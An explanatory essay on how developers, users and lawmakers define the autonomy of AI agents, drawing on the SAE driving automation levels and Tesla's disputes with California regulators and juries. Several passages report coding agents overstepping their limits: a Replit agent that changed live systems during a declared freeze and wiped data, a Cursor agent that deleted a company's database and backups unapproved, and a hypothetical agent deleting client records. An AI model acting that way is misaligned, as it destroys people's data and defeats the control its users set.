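# Whose definition of autonomy governs AI agents: developers, users and the law

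## What autonomy means for an AI agent, and who defines it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions in an environment, usually through tools, to carry out a request. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. The tools are programs the model can call, such as a web browser, a file editor or a terminal that runs typed commands. With tools, an agent can send an email itself instead of drafting it for a person to send, as a chatbot would. The agent repeatedly gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome until it finishes or something stops it.

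Autonomy generally means operating without human involvement. Developers, users and lawmakers all apply the word to AI agents, but a developer may use it to describe how they designed the agent to run, a user to describe whether the agent can safely run unsupervised, and a lawmaker to determine whether a rule applies. None of these uses requires the agent to have free will. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, uses "autonomy" only for technical automation without a human in the loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a property of engineering and deployment, without assuming anything about consciousness.

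The word "agent" has no standard definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), which compares the wording of two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. An agent that stops for approval before every step fits OpenAI's definition poorly, because that definition requires independence, but it fits Anthropic's well enough, since the model still picks the steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's products, defines an agent more broadly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This broader definition has the advantage of leaving open how much autonomy an agent has.

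### Agency and autonomy

Writers on AI often use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, but Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate them in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it, where "intention" means only an impetus to act. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement.

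Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can do very little, so its agency is low. But if it runs all day in the background of an application, doing large numbers of sums unsupervised, its autonomy is high. An agent that has many tools but often stops to ask the user for feedback has more agency than the calculator agent but less autonomy.

Other authors define these terms differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a separate term, "action space", for the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach, whereas Feng and colleagues count an agent's tools towards its agency. Staufer and colleagues, who include Feng, make autonomy one of four conditions for agency, along with pursuing complex goals, changing the environment and handling varied tasks. By their test, the calculator agent would not qualify for the index, however long it ran.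 Feng and colleagues' separation of agency from autonomy is worth keeping, because adding a tool and removing a supervisor are different decisions with different risks.

### Four meanings of autonomy

Even setting agency aside, "autonomy" can still refer to four different things about an agent: what it can do (its capability), what it may do without asking a person first (its permission), how long it runs on its own, and whether anyone is watching it.

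Capability and permission are the easiest to confuse. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need approval before starting it. They grade capability and permission on separate scales, and describe a working data engineering agent with a high grade for capability and a deliberately lower one for permission. Feng and colleagues likewise point out that a highly capable agent may do very well on benchmarks and still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

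Permission also depends on the setting. *ARC* (2026), a paper on the governance of robots, points out that a robot authorized to run a warehouse by itself loses that authorization when somebody moves it to a care home, even though it keeps the ability. A gain in capability does not bring permission with it either. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, gives the example of an agent that investigates faults with read-only access. Once it can choose its own diagnostic queries, it is a more capable investigator, but it still cannot change anything.

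In Zheng and colleagues' approach, an organization first assesses what an agent can do, then chooses a level of permission at or below that. This is sensible policy, but people don't always do this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a system may have broad permissions and perform poorly on long tasks. Nothing technical prevents a user from giving a weak agent full access to a company's servers.

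"May" is also ambiguous because a person can forbid an action by saying so or make it impossible by withholding access. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit during a "code and action freeze", which he had declared to prevent changes to live systems. The agent changed them anyway and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Lemkin's posts, as recounted in Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Lemkin's instructions did not permit the changes, but the agent evidently still had the access it needed to make them.

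Running time is a third matter, since an agent with narrow permissions can run unattended for a long time. In one test in *GenericAgent* (2026), the agent started work once its user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and it chose its own tasks during an overnight session. The developers had limited it to inspection, reporting, building tools and reversible local maintenance. They prohibited it from publishing, making payments or making destructive changes to the system. Another agent might run for ten seconds with full authority to spend money. Running time is also a poor measure of capability because, as Anthropic points out, a more capable model may finish the same work faster.

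Users who stop approving each of an agent's actions may still be monitoring it, so permission settings alone don't show how closely users supervise it. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, experienced users let the agent act without individual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, though it acknowledges that experienced users may simply set harder tasks that need more input.

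A person can also watch an agent without being able to do much. Staufer and colleagues found that two browser agents, one from Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no means of involvement once a task had begun. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four had none despite executing tasks autonomously. The researchers worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so they could have missed an undocumented stop button. On several business platforms, people are closely involved during setup, when they choose what triggers the agent and what it may access. The agent then runs whenever a new email arrives or a database changes, with no human involvement during the task.

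All of these meanings allow for degrees, but *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) offers a rival definition that does not. It defines an agent as autonomous when no person or organization retains authority over its behaviour, regardless of where its goals came from or how long it runs. The overnight agent is not autonomous by this test, since it worked under a policy that somebody had set and could presumably withdraw. Few commercial products would pass, because a customer normally keeps authority over what the agent does. The definition captures something that people fear about AI, but it is of little help in telling one coding agent from another.

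### The older scales

Researchers were grading autonomy long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale runs from human control to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. At one of the levels in between, the computer informs the human only if asked. The scale mixes two of the four meanings of autonomy, since it grades both who decides and what the human gets to see. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined it by dividing a task into four stages, so that a designer can choose how far to automate each one: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Human-Centered Artificial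 Intelligence* (2020) objects that the field is still dominated by a single scale from human to computer, which represents only cases where more automation means less human control. It proposes separate axes for human control and automation, so that a system can score high on both. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace a line from the 1978 scale through the driving automation levels to current work on AI. Their framework rates an agent's risk by scoring human supervision, the actions the agent can perform and the systems it can reach as separate items.

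### Who defines autonomy, and what for

Three roles recur in disputes about agents. The developer builds the agent, the deployer puts it into service under its own authority, and the user gives it a task. One party can hold more than one role. For example, a programmer who installs a coding agent for a one-person business is both deployer and user. The user can also be software. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a chatbot becomes the user of a specialist agent when it passes that agent a medical question.

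The roles are hard to separate on platforms where businesses assemble their own agents. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product. The platform company cannot anticipate every setting where customers will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

Developers need a definition of autonomy to design agents, and they also use the word to sell them. Feng and colleagues show that, even with the same model, tools and environment, a developer can choose whether the agent waits for instructions, consults the user along the way or proceeds alone. Their scale grades agents by the role left to the user. Buyers, however, take "autonomous" to mean that the agent will save them labour, so an honest account of how often it stops to ask would weaken the sales pitch.

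Users have a more immediate need to know when they can safely stop watching an agent. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and others in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go in response. A careful definition in a developer's design documents does not help these users unless the product makes it visible.

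Lawmakers have to decide which systems a rule covers and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Engineers can work with degrees of autonomy, but a court or regulator eventually needs a yes-or-no answer about whether a rule applies. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), on the European Union's AI Act, suggests that levels of automation could still help developers and regulators distinguish a system that recommends from one that supports a decision. The level alone does not determine who is liable for a mistake.

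A disagreement about who sets an agent's autonomy underlies these different needs. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision by the developer. Anthropic describes it as emerging in each deployment from the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design. Anthropic's view is convenient for a company that sells agents, since it spreads the responsibility, but it also has evidence behind it. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and many users turn that off, so the same software runs under close control in one office and under hardly any in another. The developer still set that default and decided to let users change it.

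### The example agent

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider, according to founder Jer Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that no human had approved the deletion. In real incidents, the settings, instructions and marketing are rarely all on record, and the parties may dispute them, but an invented case can specify them in advance.

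In a hypothetical example, a developer advertises an AI agent as an "autonomous software engineer" but tells users in the manual that they must review every change. By default, the agent asks the user before it runs each command. A user at a small firm has switched on auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. While running unattended for 40 minutes, the agent deletes a client's customer records.

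## How the driving automation levels are assigned

Many scales for AI agents copy the driving automation levels, six grades numbered 0 to 5 for how a driving feature divides the work between a person and a car. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the levels in its standard SAE J3016. The first version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), defined only the top three levels in detail. SAE took most of the scheme from levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added a sixth for full automation. The standard began as a shared technical vocabulary and later grew to cover the human roles in driving, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a review of its first ten years. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for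 Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has 41 pages of definitions, examples and warnings against common misreadings.

### The terms

SAE International uses the term "dynamic driving task" for what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. The term excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, so a fleet of driverless taxis would not gain a level by choosing its own routes or destinations. The levels therefore don't measure the ability to choose one's own goals, which people often associate with autonomy.

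A feature also has to do its part of the driving task continuously to raise a car above Level 0. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with no other automation is at Level 0. So is a car with conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed without reacting to the car in front.

A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it to work in, such as place, road type, weather, time of day and speed. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

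Fallback is the response when a failure prevents the feature from doing its part of the driving, or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. A person may take over. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, for example on the road shoulder with the hazard lights on. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. A feature could drive well in traffic jams but be unable to reach a safe stop by itself when a radar sensor fails.

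### Sorting a feature into a level

To assign a level, the maker answers five questions about a feature. Does it control steering or speed? Does it control both at once? Does it also watch the road and respond to what happens there? Does it also perform the fallback? Is it limited to an operational design domain? The answers produce six combinations:

| Level | Name in 2021 | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
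|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver does one, feature the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Feature | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Feature | Feature | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Feature | Feature | Feature | Limited |
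| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Feature | Feature | Feature | Unlimited |

Drivers have to watch the road at Level 2 but not at Level 3. Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free feature, steers and controls speed but is still Level 2. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained that this is because Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. It therefore uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention, and turns itself off if the driver is not.

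At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over on request, and the feature must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International compares this readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring it. SAE also expects the person to notice an obvious mechanical failure without an alert. Its examples include a burst tyre, which pulls the car to one side and is hard to miss, and a broken suspension part, which someone absorbed in a film might mistake for a rough road.

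A Level 3 feature may be able to pull over by itself when the road has a free shoulder. It is still Level 3 if it can't do so on a bridge without one, because Level 4 requires the feature to reach a minimal risk condition whenever it needs to. The user of a Level 4 highway feature can therefore sleep, and if they don't wake up when the highway ends, the car stops safely by itself.

Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in removing the limits on conditions. The feature must handle any road and weather that a typical driver could reasonably manage, though it may pull over and wait out a flood or a white-out snowstorm. SAE acknowledges that it combined two separate matters, the division of work and the range of conditions, into one set of levels for simplicity. As a result, a higher level is not always harder to engineer. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades,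 while a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

SAE calls the levels nominal, meaning the numbers are labels and not a ranking, and it rules out fractions such as 2.5. Some suppliers still use "Level 2-Plus", but Wendling told SAE International that no such level exists. People understandably read the numbers as a ranking, though, because they run from 0 to 5 and the names run from "No" to "Full".

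### One car with two features

A car can have several features at different levels, so the level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car. Suppose a car has a highway assistant that steers and controls speed at the same time. Its maker did not design it to recognize every hazard, and instructs the driver in the manual to keep watching the road. The assistant is therefore Level 2, and the driver has to deal with any failure.

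After leaving the highway, the driver switches off the assistant and drives at Level 0 to a shopping centre. The driver gets out at the car park entrance and sends the car to find a space. The parking feature steers, controls speed, watches for pedestrians and brings the car to a safe stop if a sensor fails. That makes it at least Level 4, but it works only in certain car parks, so it is not Level 5.

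This car has no single correct level. Calling it "Level 4" would be accurate when it drives slowly around a car park but dangerously misleading on the highway. Journalists still assign levels to whole cars, as Božović (2026) does in the headline *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*. This does little harm with Waymo's driverless taxis, because SAE International accepts that the feature and the vehicle effectively have the same level when all the vehicle's normal trips are driverless. It does more harm with a car that people also drive themselves.

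### Design intent

A feature's maker answers the five questions and assigns the level, drawing on what it knows from designing, developing and testing the feature. The level reflects design intent, meaning the roles that the maker designed the feature and its user to have. The maker also defines how people should use the feature. In the 2021 edition, SAE International states that no complete set of tests can conclusively identify or verify a feature's level.

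The level therefore does not automatically change with what happens on the road. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the person who must take over. A Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 on a road it cannot handle. A Level 4 feature on a test car stays at Level 4 even though a test driver has to supervise it.

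If the level depended on behaviour instead of the company's intent, it would change every time a driver glanced at a phone, and nobody could know their role before setting off. But relying on intent means that two test cars could follow the same route, each with an attentive person who brakes at the same junction, and an onlooker could not tell that one was Level 2 and the other Level 4. The levels would differ because one company intends to sell driver support and the other intends to run driverless taxis.

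Although the levels depend on design intent, a feature that sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3, whatever its maker calls it. Wendling gave SAE International the example of a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The vehicle is Level 3 if a worker in an operations centre steers it around with a joystick, but Level 4 if the worker sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself. The two manoeuvres could look identical from the pavement, so anyone checking the company's claim would need to know what happened in the operations centre.

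J3016 covers only motor vehicles, so it assigns no level to the example agent that deleted a client's customer records. Reasoning similar to J3016's would start with the agent's design and the instructions to its users. Under the manual, users must review every change, so this user would count as a supervisor who had stopped supervising. But the developer also designed the auto-approval setting, which makes that classification less clear.

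Leaving classification to the maker creates a conflict of interest. Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference between a Level 2 feature that needs supervision and a driverless Level 4 system. Drivers who overestimate the automation may stop paying the constant attention Level 2 requires. A maker could also gain from understating what a feature does. If it calls a very capable feature Level 2 and tells the driver to supervise, it can blame the driver for whatever the feature misses.

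Wendling said in the interview with SAE International that a company that promises Level 3 and delivers Level 2 risks serious liability, and that its competitors are likely to call it out. J3016 imposes no requirements of its own, so these checks come from courts and competitors. They seem better suited to catching exaggeration than understatement, because a competitor has little reason to complain that a rival's product is more capable than its label.

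### "Autonomous", "self-driving" and the law

SAE International advises against using the word "autonomous", although people often treat J3016 as a scale of autonomy. SAE notes that researchers in robotics and AI have long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently. That meaning already combines capability with permission. Casual use then widened it until it meant roughly the same as "automated".

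SAE objects that this wider use obscures whether a vehicle depends on anything outside itself. It says a car that relies on outside sources for important data should be called "cooperative". People also disagree about which levels "autonomous" covers. Some reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some state laws apply it from roughly Level 3 up. In legal theory, autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced driving system lacks it because the system runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

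"Self-driving" has the same problem. It can mean that no driver is present, that no person is performing the driving task, or that a system is performing any part of it. In the last sense, a car with adaptive cruise control is self-driving. SAE prefers "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle", where ADS stands for automated driving system. But SAE has not always followed its own advice. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated-driving graphic* (2019) described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy".

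The 2021 edition describes the levels as "technical rather than legal" and descriptive rather than normative. Classifying a feature as Level 3 does not imply that it is safe or lawful, and words such as "driver" and "operate" may have other meanings in law. Yet one of the purposes SAE International lists for the standard is to answer questions about the scope of laws and regulations. The two positions are compatible because a legislature can borrow engineers' terms and write its own rules about duties and liability. But if it borrows the levels unchanged, it also adopts their reliance on design intent, and how a company classifies its product could then determine which rules apply to it.

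### The summary chart and the 2026 revision

Wendling told SAE International that J3016 is an engineering standard "not really aimed at the general public". For the public, SAE issued a one-page chart in 2016 and has since redrawn it. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, reproduces the chart's content but uses the deprecated word "autonomous" in its title.

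The chart divides the levels by whether "you are driving", although the committee used "operate" instead of "drive" in the standard. For Level 2, the chart states that the driver must constantly supervise, but it lists only steering, braking and acceleration as what the features do, so readers don't learn which events a Level 2 feature might fail to recognize. Wendling admitted to SAE International that the committee had found no correct way to show watching for events and responding to them in a graphic. For Level 3, the chart includes the instruction to drive when the feature requests it, but not that people are supposed to notice a burst tyre without a request. It also omits that the levels reflect design intent, so a reader could easily mistake a level for a test result.

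In September 2026 SAE revised the standard and rewrote the short descriptions of the levels. According to a reseller's listing of the new edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), Level 2 is now described as driver support for steering and speed, with continual supervision by the driver. The description drops the word "automation", which was in the old label, "Partial Driving Automation". At Level 3, a person must drive after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", such as a burst tyre. Level 4, formerly "High", now means automated driving under defined conditions, with no human driving needed to mitigate risk. Level 5, formerly "Full", extends this to all conditions in which humans can drive.

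Much of the surrounding text is the same as in 2021. The level still applies to the engaged feature, and a driver who fails to watch the road still has the role of driver. SAE International added a note that the document is not a safety standard, and a warning that the new short descriptions are "NOT the definitions", which are in the body of the text. People may well overlook that warning, because the new description of Level 2 is clear enough that many readers will see no need to look further. "Partial Driving Automation" was too vague for anyone to mistake for a definition.

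## How regulators and juries treated the driving levels

Under SAE J3016, a maker assigns the level of its own driving feature, but regulators, juries and legislatures decide for themselves what legal consequences that level has. The best-known disputes concern the carmaker Tesla. Its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving products, whose names don't refer to the driver, are both Level 2, so they steer and control speed while the driver watches the road.

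### California's case over the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, and it can suspend a licence over misleading advertising. In November 2023 it filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the agency objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a sentence Tesla had used since May 2021, mainly on its website, describing a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV said that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla ran the advertisements, and still could not in December 2025.

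Tesla tried to have the case dismissed before the hearing. Its lawyers argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they already could, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported. Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox let the case go ahead. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the proposed decision of November 20 went against Tesla, and the DMV adopted the decision's findings on December 16.

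The judge ruled against both of Tesla's names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", but for different reasons, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. Tesla has long said that "Autopilot" refers to aircraft systems that do most of the work but still need a pilot, and the judge accepted that the word was not plainly false. But a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car does not need the driver's constant attention, and the judge held that exploiting such ambiguity is unlawful. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla, which was selling the product for thousands of dollars, had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally.

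The judge considered what a reasonable consumer would believe after reading the advertisement, and then whether that belief was true. In a passage of the decision quoted by the Daily Dot, the judge described the belief behind "Full Self-Driving Capability" as wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter". A buyer who looks away from the road because they think the car can drive itself is mistaken about both what the car can do and what the law allows.

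Tesla also defended the sentence on its website as a statement of future intent. J3016 partly supports that argument, because a feature's level depends on what its maker intends. But the judge pointed out that the sentence was in the present tense. Its readers were also customers, who would be driving the car as it was when they bought it.

The DMV did not have to challenge the Level 2 classification to win. Its announcement does not mention the SAE levels, and Tesla itself insisted that drivers must supervise. The names were misleading because the system was correctly classified as Level 2, which requires a driver to supervise. Electrek reported that Tesla had been telling the public and the DMV different things. A company that does this can get the sales benefit of a high level and the lighter regulation of a low one.

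The proposed decision would have suspended Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The judge ruled out compensation for buyers because nobody had established a quantifiable financial loss. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on February 17, 2026, that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January it had discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*.

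### Tesla's defence and its suit against the agency

Tesla complied with the California DMV's order, but in a complaint dated February 13, 2026, it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate it. Tesla said the order "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). A win would clear Tesla's record but would not require it to bring back the old names.

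Tesla's main argument is that it always told drivers to supervise. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's claims that its manuals and marketing repeatedly state that the systems are not autonomous, that nobody can buy or use them without seeing these warnings, and that the DMV produced no evidence that any California consumer was actually confused. Tesla also argues that the agency had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 without acting.

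Tesla's complaint about the agency's delay may be fair, but it has no bearing on what buyers understood. The argument about warnings is stronger, because a buyer who reads that the car needs constant supervision has received accurate information. However, Tesla's own evidence undercuts it. A poll by an expert the company hired for the DMV case found that the names had left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Electrek is a trade site openly hostile to Tesla's marketing, so its description of the poll deserves some caution.

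Buyers who sued Tesla have had less success than the DMV. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, broke up a class action by customers who alleged that Tesla had deceived them into believing that its cars could fully drive themselves. The court found no proof that all the class members had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The DMV did not need such proof because it could rely on what a reasonable person would make of an advertisement. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

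### What drivers take the names to permit

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, has tested how the names of driving systems affect what drivers think is safe. For *What's in a Name?* (2019), its researcher Eric Teoh surveyed just over 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them the names but not the makers. With "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist). Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% or fewer for the others.

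This is good evidence about the name, because the respondents had little other information, but it is weaker evidence about owners, who have seen the warnings that Tesla relies on in its defence.

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, also of the IIHS, surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems for *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2022). Among Autopilot users, 42% said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, so the warnings had evidently not persuaded everyone. The figure was 53% for Super Cruise users and 12% for users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

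A name therefore can't be the whole explanation. "Super Cruise" prompted fewer mistaken answers than "Autopilot" among people who had only heard the names, yet its users were the most relaxed of the three groups. One likely reason is that Super Cruise lets them take their hands off the wheel, and people learn from using a car as well as from its marketing. The groups had also chosen their own cars, so they may have differed before they used the systems. Regulating names is still worthwhile because false impressions at the point of sale are easy to prevent, but it would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

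### The levels in California law

California enacted *Vehicle Code section 24011.5* while the Tesla case was under way. Since January 2023, the law has prohibited manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a "partial driving automation feature" in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe it makes the car autonomous. They must also give each buyer a separate notice describing the feature's functions and limits. The law defines such a feature as one that meets the Level 2 description in the April 2021 edition of J3016.

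Tying a law to one edition of the standard keeps the law's meaning stable, but California's statute now depends on a label that the engineers dropped in their September 2026 revision.

California calls vehicles at the higher levels "autonomous", a word that SAE advises against. The DMV finalized its rules on April 28, 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. They define an "autonomous vehicle" as one that can operate, within the conditions set for it, without a person physically controlling it or monitoring its driving. The vehicle must be able to meet the definition of Level 3, 4 or 5, or be designed to meet it. As in J3016, a test car counts even while a test driver sits at the wheel ready to take over.

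The DMV does not leave the classification to the maker, though. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, it may use any relevant information to decide whether a feature belongs at Level 3 or above, including the maker's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency added these examples so that companies would know what evidence it might use. SAE considers it impossible to prove a feature's level conclusively, but a regulator needs only enough evidence to justify applying a rule.

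This matters most when a company understates its product. A maker that calls a very capable feature Level 2 avoids the permits that California requires for autonomous vehicles. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can disagree with that label based on how the car drives. It can also consider the advertising, since media coverage of a company's promises is presumably relevant to what the company designed the car to do.

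The level also determines what a company must report once its cars are on the road. The maker of a Level 3 vehicle reports each time a person had to take over because the system failed. For Levels 4 and 5, the agency asks for reports of immobilized vehicles, which makes sense because a driverless car that can't continue has nobody inside to move it.

Section 228.32 of the new regulations, which the California DMV adopted at the same time, covers advertising. A manufacturer may advertise a vehicle as autonomous only if the vehicle meets the definition and the company held the right permit when it built it. The rule also covers advertisements that never use the word, if their terms would probably make "a reasonably prudent person" believe that the vehicle is autonomous. In California advertising, "autonomous" therefore describes the company's legal status as well as the car's abilities.

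None of these rules applies to software that does not drive. But if a regulator judged the example agent by the reasoning in the Tesla decision, the developer could not rely on its manual alone. The agent is advertised as an "autonomous software engineer", and a reasonable buyer could conclude that nobody needs to review every change.

### Benavides v. Tesla

California's naming law expressly does not change civil liability, so a carmaker that follows it can still lose in front of a jury. Tesla lost a civil jury trial in federal court in Florida over a crash on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot switched on and bent down to pick up a dropped phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

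In August 2025 the Miami jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage.

Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and was looking for his phone instead of at the road. McGee said he had trusted the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In J3016's terms, the road was outside the operational design domain. Under the standard, a maker should define those limits but does not have to enforce them.

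Under J3016, McGee would count as the driver throughout, regardless of what he believed about the car or where he was looking. The jury's split is compatible with that, because it gave him about two-thirds of the blame, but being the driver did not make him solely responsible. Level 2 describes who is supposed to watch the road, and a jury can still find that the maker should have expected drivers to stop watching and done more about it.

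Juries give percentages and amounts without explaining them, so it is unclear from the verdict how much the name "Autopilot" contributed. But the verdict shows how expensive a minority share of the fault can be. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek, and it settled at least four other Autopilot crash cases in the months after the verdict.

A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took its challenge to a federal appeals court. On July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking that court to overturn the award, or at least to cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million, three times the $43 million in compensatory damages. The three states argue that the trial court failed to apply a limit in Florida law and that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.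 The second argument does not depend on how Tesla described its product. A Florida state senator also proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026.

### Great Britain's self-driving test

British lawmakers wrote their own test. In January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, published a joint report, *Automated Vehicles*. They declined to tie the law to the six SAE levels and advised against using "autonomous" in statute. They wanted a single legal distinction between features that assist a driver and features that drive.

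Legal responsibility for the driving depends on whether a feature counts as driver assistance or self-driving. With driver assistance, the person at the wheel has all the usual duties. Once a self-driving feature is in control, that person becomes a "user-in-charge", who still has duties such as carrying insurance but cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The company that sought authorization for the vehicle is then responsible for how it drives.

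Because so much depends on whether a car counts as self-driving, the Law Commissions set a demanding test. A car qualifies only if it is safe while nobody monitors it. It may hand control back only through a clear demand that the user can see, hear and feel, and it must give the user enough time to work out what is happening on the road. SAE expects more of its Level 3 user, so a Level 3 feature might or might not qualify in Britain, depending on how much it relies on the user to notice a failure without an alert.

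Parliament adopted most of this scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but used the word that the Law Commissions had advised against. Under section 1(5), a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, not an individual, is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

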